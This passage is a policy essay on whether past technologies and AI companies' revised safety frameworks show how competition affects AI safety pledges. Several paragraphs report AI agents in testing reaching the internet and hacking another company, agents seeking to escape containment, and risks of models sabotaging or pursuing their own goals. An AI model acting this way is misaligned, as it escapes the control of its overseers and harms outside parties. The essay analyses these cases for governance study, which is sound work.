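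Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that people now ask whether AI is having an "Asilomar moment", as they did of gene editing. Berg's committee had an advantage that would be hard to recreate, since most of the people it asked to stop work were academics with public grants and no investors to repay. Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetic engineering, observes that private companies and their financial demands were rare in biotechnology in 1975 and are now everywhere.

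## The view that AI is too different for the precedents to guide us

Sceptics think AI is too different from recombinant DNA for it to help to ask whether AI is having an "Asilomar moment", and they say much the same about comparisons with reactors, networks and social media. AI is advancing faster than those technologies did. Its products are software that people can copy, and some can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Some of the harm might be irreversible. Other differences seem to favour AI, since some of the leading companies were founded by people worried about safety, and those companies' leaders ask governments to regulate them.

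Most of these differences turn out to have at least a partial precedent. Irreversible harm is the main exception.

### Copyable software

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared AI with four earlier technologies. These were nuclear technology, the internet, genetic engineering and encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Vermeer asked whether each technology posed serious risks to safety or security, whether it had military as well as civilian uses, whether it was expensive to develop, and whether it depended on physical things that a government could control.

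Nuclear technology meets all four tests. Governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for enriched uranium, test explosions and missiles. The internet posed no obvious safety risk when it began. Genetic engineering alarmed people in the 1970s and was fairly cheap, but the work nearly always involved physical material such as cell cultures.

Encryption was cheap too, but it consisted mainly of mathematics and software, which makes it the closest match for a finished AI model. Vermeer also treats it as a warning. For about two decades the US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones. The policy probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals. Engineers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards to satisfy the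 rules, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice. A National Academies report criticised the policy in 1996, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years.

Vermeer's conclusions about AI are conditional:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear controls, perhaps including an international agency.
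- If it poses little danger, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, aggressive controls might fail as they did with encryption. Governments would do better to help researchers agree on rules, as the National Academies did for genetic engineering.

A frontier AI model can fit the first description and then, within months, the third. Training one takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which a government could track, but the finished model is a file. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that rivals can match the best models within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They expect that any attempt to keep dangerous abilities scarce would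 need increasingly harsh controls.

This is a good argument about stopping the spread of AI, but it is less relevant to whether a company keeps its promises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the Millstone plant closed without having to track uranium, because it knew who ran the plant and had the legal power to stop them. The frontier AI companies are just as easy to find.

Copying matters more once a company has released a model for anyone to download. The Federal Aviation Administration could ground every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States after the second crash, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A safety rule for such models has to apply before release, just as a reactor needs a licence before it operates. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can still withdraw it.

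### Speed and the "normal technology" argument

AI's abilities have grown very quickly. Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and, by 2026, were using AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that better AI does not immediately change the world. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Each step takes time. Electric generators were widespread for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers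 had to expand their road tests gradually to keep them safe.

Surveys seem to show generative AI spreading faster than personal computers did. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers after three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and the surveys count someone who asks one question a week as a user.

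"Normal" is a slightly misleading word for this position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and explains that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. They point out that firms have often competed by neglecting safety, as in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Firms did this because they could push the cost of accidents onto other people, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most cautious and is now ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media went worse because harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses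 of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about competition between countries. They compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, and claim that nuclear power had no arms race. But worry about the Soviet Union was one reason the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved the Detroit reactor despite its safety experts' doubts. They call it "theoretically possible" that a government would accept risks at home so that its industry could win abroad, but the AEC came close to doing this.

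By late 2026 the economic half of their argument was holding up fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted in May that growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Lee Vinsel (2026) told historians in November, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, that people were taking up AI in a way so ordinary it was boring. Critics doubt that this will last. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if nobody slows down, but might not.

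Narayanan has become more guarded about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, had earlier quoted him as saying that it would probably follow the usual patterns. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of such a break. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The qualification is reasonable, but it means the framework cannot reassure anyone who expects such a break soon.

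Slow adoption delays job losses but does much less to protect people from criminals, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

Extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, from Collingridge's 1980 book on controlling technology. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet see what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, changing it is expensive. Congress gave nuclear power an independent regulator 17 years after the first full-scale plant opened. If the cost of training the largest AI models kept growing at its rate since 2016, it would rise about a thousandfold in less than half that time. Cost is a crude measure of what a model can do, but rules based on the first models could be badly out of date by then.

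### Systems that act on their own

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another company. Incidents like this led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

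The first admission matters most here. They originally argued that most of the danger lay in the use of AI across society, where adoption is slow, but these agents did damage before the public had adopted anything.

But the company failed in a familiar way. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of control would have prevented the most prominent incident, and that OpenAI had not used them adequately. Babcock & Wilcox likewise had a warning about its reactors before the Three Mile Island accident and did not pass it on to customers. Even if the technology is new, the organisations that build it can neglect precautions for the same reasons that earlier ones did.

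Recombinant DNA is a partial precedent for AI agents. Bacteria reproduce on their own, yet years of contained experiments produced no demonstrated harm. AI's early record is worse because its containment has already failed in public. AI agents, unlike bacteria, can also look for ways to escape containment.

Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from the incidents because they think the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and because the public reacted fiercely. If dangers keep appearing on a small scale first, companies and governments will have chances to learn from them. The nuclear record supports this only in part. The industry made little use of the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse, and the hole in that plant's reactor lid later grew unnoticed for years.

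People can learn from accidents only if they survive them and can repair the damage. Airlines, reactor owners and social media companies all became safer, or agreed to become safer, after harm had occurred. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that the risk from most technologies grows with the number built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. A single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even a safety regime as successful as nuclear power's would not be good enough. None of the four histories contains a harm of that kind, and only the biologists of 1974 stopped work before anything had gone wrong.

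### Companies that warn about their own products

An industry warning of its own dangers is less unusual than it seems. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1954 that nuclear accidents were possible. The company probably did fear liability, and that fear also helped to secure government insurance in 1957, at taxpayers' risk.

Critics make similar charges about AI. Some say that companies call their products dangerous to advertise them, or to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which frightened governments would let only a few large companies build AI.

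The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all three. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other people were willing to give up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

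Alexander's second argument is that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. The adviser says OpenAI's president kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Alexander adds that a plot of this kind would be very stupid. A company that calls its product deadly strengthens the case of anyone who later sues it.

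These arguments make it hard to believe that the warnings are mainly a trick, but they don't show that the warnings are correct or that a sincere company will act on its fears. Karpf (2026) makes the first objection in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, while granting that the people who issue the warnings are sincere. Buterin finds it disturbing that people who think AI might destroy the world are still building it at full speed. He thinks their plan to reach powerful AI first and then make it safe is much the same as openly trying to dominate.

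Good intentions can also produce rules that help incumbents, so it is more useful to compare what a proposed rule would cost the company that supports it and that company's rivals than to guess at motives. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) claims that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated, which could happen even if everyone involved were honest.

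The precedent for relying on founders' sincerity is not encouraging either. WhatsApp's founders sincerely opposed advertising, but their opposition no longer protected the service after they left. An AI founder's beliefs in 2013 may tell us little about the company after the founder has gone.

Some people think the nuclear industry offers a better model. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, which is how reactor owners came to see themselves after Three Mile Island. Those owners set up an inspection body that could put real pressure on its members. But most of them had local monopolies, so they could share information about their failures without losing customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed their efforts. AI companies compete for the same customers and have no comparable regulator.

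### Technologies that people held back

People who make predictions about AI often assume that someone will build any sufficiently valuable technology, whatever the rules. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for exceptions and described three.

Geoengineering would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. Italy banned nuclear power, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines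 without them.

The history of earlier technologies counts against the claim that commercial pressure always overcomes efforts to limit their use. Social norms did much to limit use, especially where regulators enforced them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because they get the blame for approving something harmful and little credit for approving something good. Limits on use then slowed later progress. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but after about 1970 opposition and regulation reduced the number built, so the industry learned less.

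Restraint on geoengineering counts for less than the dollar figures suggest, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public, and no company could have charged the world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, and expects companies to capture more of the value of AI. Restraint can also end abruptly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

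Restraint weakened in the same way in genetic engineering. Scientists kept to the pause of 1974, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first babies with edited genes, despite his country's regulations and scientists' repeated calls for restraint. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about his work and did not stop him. In 1974 only a few biologists were involved, and they mostly argued about laboratory safety. By 2018 there were more people involved, more money at stake and deeper ethical disagreements. AI looks more like the later case. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, even many of the people who signed it ignored it.

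### What four histories can show

The table compares the main American histories. The last column gives the time from first commercial use to the first binding rule or settlement that dealt with the main complaint.

| | Commitment at the start | What survived | What enforced it | Who paid for failure | Years to a binding correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A legal duty to protect the public, held by an agency that also promoted the industry | Licensing, hearings and the safety committee | Statute, and a regulator that could close plants | Mainly the owner at Three Mile Island | 17 (1957 to 1974) |
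| The internet | Research use only, service to remote places and an open standard | The open standard | Loss of connection to other networks | Remote customers and victims of hijacked traffic | 6 for remote service (1990 to 1996); none for routing security |
| Genetic engineering | Containment matched to risk | Containment matched to risk, and local review committees | Research grants, and drug law for medicines | Nobody, as far as is known | None for medicines, which older law covered; federal guidelines remain voluntary for companies without federal grants |
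| Social media | Pledges about privacy and, at WhatsApp, advertising | No advertisements in WhatsApp's personal chats | Very little before the lawsuits | Users and their families, then Meta | 22 (2004 to 2026) |

Protections tended to last where a company or university that broke them would have lost something it needed, such as a licence, a grant or a connection. Corrections came sooner where an existing law applied, and later where the harm was hard to trace. Exceptions include WhatsApp, which stayed free of advertisements for eleven years after its sale, and biotechnology companies, which apparently followed guidelines that nobody could enforce against them.

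Four cases are very few. Suppose an explanation has an even chance of fitting each history by luck. It will fit all four one time in 16. But a writer who tries ten unrelated explanations has a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits them all:

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

The cases aren't independent either, since all four are American and social media was built on the internet. Some of the dates are debatable. Counting from Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, for instance, would cut social media's delay from 22 years to 14.

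Fame also affects which cases people study. Vermeer chose technologies partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Technologies whose makers quietly kept or quietly broke their promises would attract less attention.

We also cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. An independent regulator might have rejected the Detroit reactor in 1956, or approved it with the same conditions. The studies of airlines after deregulation and of reactors after their sale are better evidence, but safety rules stayed in force in both industries. The studies therefore do not show what competition does without such rules, and AI companies are closer to that situation.

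Vermeer ends by quoting Matthijs Maas, who studied what nuclear arms control could teach about military AI: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Lessons about organisations are probably safer to apply to advanced AI, because AI companies still have investors, deadlines and rivals. Lessons that depend on how quickly harm spreads, or on being able to repair it, are much less safe to apply.

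## Whether AI companies' safety pledges hold against competition

Some of the safety promises AI companies have published are now old enough to check. People who expect competition to erode safety predict that a company will weaken a promise once keeping it means falling behind. People who think owners can profit from safety expect companies to keep the promises that customers, staff and investors care about. People who trust only public rules expect companies to break any voluntary promise that becomes expensive to keep.

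AI companies make most of their promises in published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

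In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the containment levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, needed no precautions. Anthropic put its own models at ASL-2 because they sometimes gave information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. The company defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

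Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures could not keep up with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In a footnote, Anthropic said that when it judged how dangerous a model was, it would not take into account that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

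In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle, although many people still read the promise to pause as firm.

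The policy did place a burden on Anthropic while it lasted. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. The same month it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users.

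### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the reasoning of the earlier two-firm example, that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. It changed the rule because it expected this pressure, before the rule had forced it to stop.

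In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Politics.** The company had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act. Federal policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
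- **Impossible requirements.** RAND considers its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Meta had a similar reason to stop studying teenagers once its research had become evidence against the company.

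The timing still gives grounds for suspicion. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, the company decided on 10 February that its newest model could not yet do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. A model with that ability would have crossed a threshold that obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the company abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. In its defence, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and the new policy requires regular reports of the same kind.

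### What replaced the promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. The table compares it with the rules that applied before February.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for the company's safeguards | Pause or delay, unless a rival was passing the threshold with weaker safeguards | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise the company decides |
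| ASL-3 safeguards | Compulsory | Compulsory, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Compulsory for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments |
| Public account of the danger | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | A report on the overall risk every three to six months |
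| Outside review of that account | Advice from outside experts | Compulsory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and make it three times as effective, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research before the rule on outside review applied.

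Anthropic's two duties to delay depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained. This first duty ends if it loses its lead. If all the rivals with such models can make that case, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any single rival's better safeguard at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay in the meantime.

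Neither duty is likely to apply often. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be unusual. The other duty requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. If there were five rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, all five would provide it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

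Conditional promises can still work if companies are able to check that the others keep theirs, because each can then be careful without falling behind competitors. Anthropic's promises might work this way if rivals made similar ones and let outsiders verify that they were kept.

Anthropic has kept its new promises so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the limits of the report's argument, such as the possibility that models have more hidden abilities than the company believes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. But Anthropic set that goal itself and judged whether it had met it, and none of these promises has yet required it to hold back a model.

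### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it did. People had supported Anthropic, or gone to work there, partly because they believed it would stop if it had to. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once scolded a critic for doubting this, writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

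Hubinger replies that he claimed only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Sam Bowman, another of its researchers, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026 and was now looking for the commitments that would do the most good.

The dispute is partly about what "commitment" means. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so the change was not a breach, but it did drop the original promise. Even Habryka thinks dropping it was right, because the old policy was "obviously unworkable and should have never been published", though he wants the company to face consequences for having made the promise. Williams and Freund also came to see the change more favourably after studying it closely, because they prefer an honest account of what a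 company will do to a promise it would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and say that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Barkett and colleagues suggested comparing the timing of such revisions with safety findings and with rivals' moves. Anthropic's revision followed both. The company had learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, which is a reason to rewrite them but not to abandon the principle of stopping. It cited its rivals as the reason for abandoning that principle. This is strong evidence that competition erodes safety, though a company that found the promise inconvenient for other reasons might also prefer to blame competitors.

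### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a version that said the company might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

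OpenAI presented this clause as a way to keep its rules realistic as other companies released powerful models. But if every company had such a clause, one careless company could lead all the others to loosen their rules, even if each stayed slightly more careful than the worst. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had also quietly stopped requiring tests of specially retrained versions of its models.

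Google made an older and plainer pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

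Google removed both promises in February 2025. Its principles now call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't rule out weapons. In a company blog post, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. The executives' argument has some merit on national defence, but people outside Google would struggle to enforce the new wording, or even to tell when the company had broken it.

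### Refusals that cost something

Two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to lift its ban on the military using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Defence officials said they had no intention of doing either, but that a supplier should not set limits on military decisions. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei replied that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

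The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that OpenAI said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

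Anthropic, the careful company in this case, lost a customer and a rival took its place, much as the two-firm example predicts, but Anthropic did not give way. It also gained popularity with the public, and CNBC reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. Mowshowitz, who was very critical of the abandoned pause, credits the company for standing firm here, and puts more hope in a stand a company takes now than in a promise to take one later.

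Moonshot, a Chinese company, made a smaller sacrifice in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, when the previous model had scored 33. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17.

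The choice did little visible harm to Moonshot's competitive position. Sebastian Raschka's December comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, still ranked Kimi as the best model that anyone could download. The choice did not make the public very safe, because a model that scores 81 per cent is still good at hacking. Moonshot also cannot recall the copies it has released, and users may be able to train some of the missing skill back in.

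### Trying to slow down together

If competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, the natural remedy is for the leading companies to slow down together. Amodei called for this in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

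On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is a form of self-regulation, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

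Agreements among rivals may also break antitrust law, which restricts competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell because customers usually end up paying more or getting less. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

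Public statements in favour of caution are weak evidence of a conspiracy, but even a weak lawsuit can make companies' lawyers nervous about meetings with competitors. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid this antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not an agreement between competitors.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he had become convinced that companies needed to slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend.

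*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. No incident had prompted these steps.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in December and estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. One would expect the postponement to be shorter than the delay, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped. The delay may do more good by making Anthropic's own model safer, which the estimate does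 not measure.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. That fits the view that owners can profit from safety, but a newly listed share can move for many reasons, and investors may have judged the delay too short to matter.

Amodei has a theory of how caution can help a company compete, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 somewhat supports this theory. But companies can also copy a weaker framework, and the mechanism works best for practices that recruits can see and that competitors can imitate without giving up much.

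The delay closely resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023, when it said it would hold back a model until its safeguards were ready, but this time the company chose to do so. Mowshowitz had written in the spring that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about it. A six-week delay while the share price was rising probably does not meet those conditions.

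### The dismissals at OpenAI

Giving outside evaluators employee-like access will help only if employees feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

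The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

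Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets from rivals, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to warn someone. Outsiders cannot judge because they cannot see the messages or the policy, which is a problem for anyone relying on the company's tests. If safety researchers at AI companies now hesitate before calling an evaluator, structural secrecy like Boeing's will grow whether or not OpenAI was right to fire these three employees.

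### Which pledges gave way

The pledges that companies weakened or dropped were mostly broad promises about the future that would have required a company to hold back even if its rivals did not. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on what other companies release, and Google removed its ban on using its AI for weapons. All three companies lawfully rewrote their pledges, and Anthropic and Google explained their changes by citing competition.

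Companies did better at keeping safeguards they had already built and at refusing particular uses of their products. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms put far more revenue at risk than most pledges do. Its new reports and goals are untested, because Anthropic has had to give up little to keep them so far. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now push companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic therefore could not easily stop publishing its framework, but it could lawfully remove the most important promise in it.

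This record supports the view that competition erodes the safety pledges that matter most in a race, but it counts against the stronger claim that competitive pressure always wins. It also supports the view that owners can profit from safety, but only in cases where customers, staff or investors noticed the sacrifice and did not mind paying for it. The Pentagon dispute is a problem for people who trust only public rules, because a company kept a limit that the government was trying to remove.

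A better test may come in early 2027. If Anthropic loses many customers to a rival before meeting its own higher standard and still waits to train, that would be good evidence that a voluntary limit can survive competition. If it starts training on schedule without showing that it has met the standard, that would support the erosion view. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if Anthropic says in advance what the standard requires and lets its evaluators report whether it has met it. Researchers could also date every change to the dozen existing frameworks and check whether companies weaken them more often after a rival's release than after a safety finding, and whether companies leave the legally required parts unchanged.

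## Whether unusual company structures protect an AI company's mission

Executives can usually rewrite a safety pledge, because they wrote it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make their missions harder to abandon by giving power over each company to people who were not supposed to share in its profits. They were guarding against mission drift, an organisation's gradual move from its founding purpose towards other aims, usually revenue.

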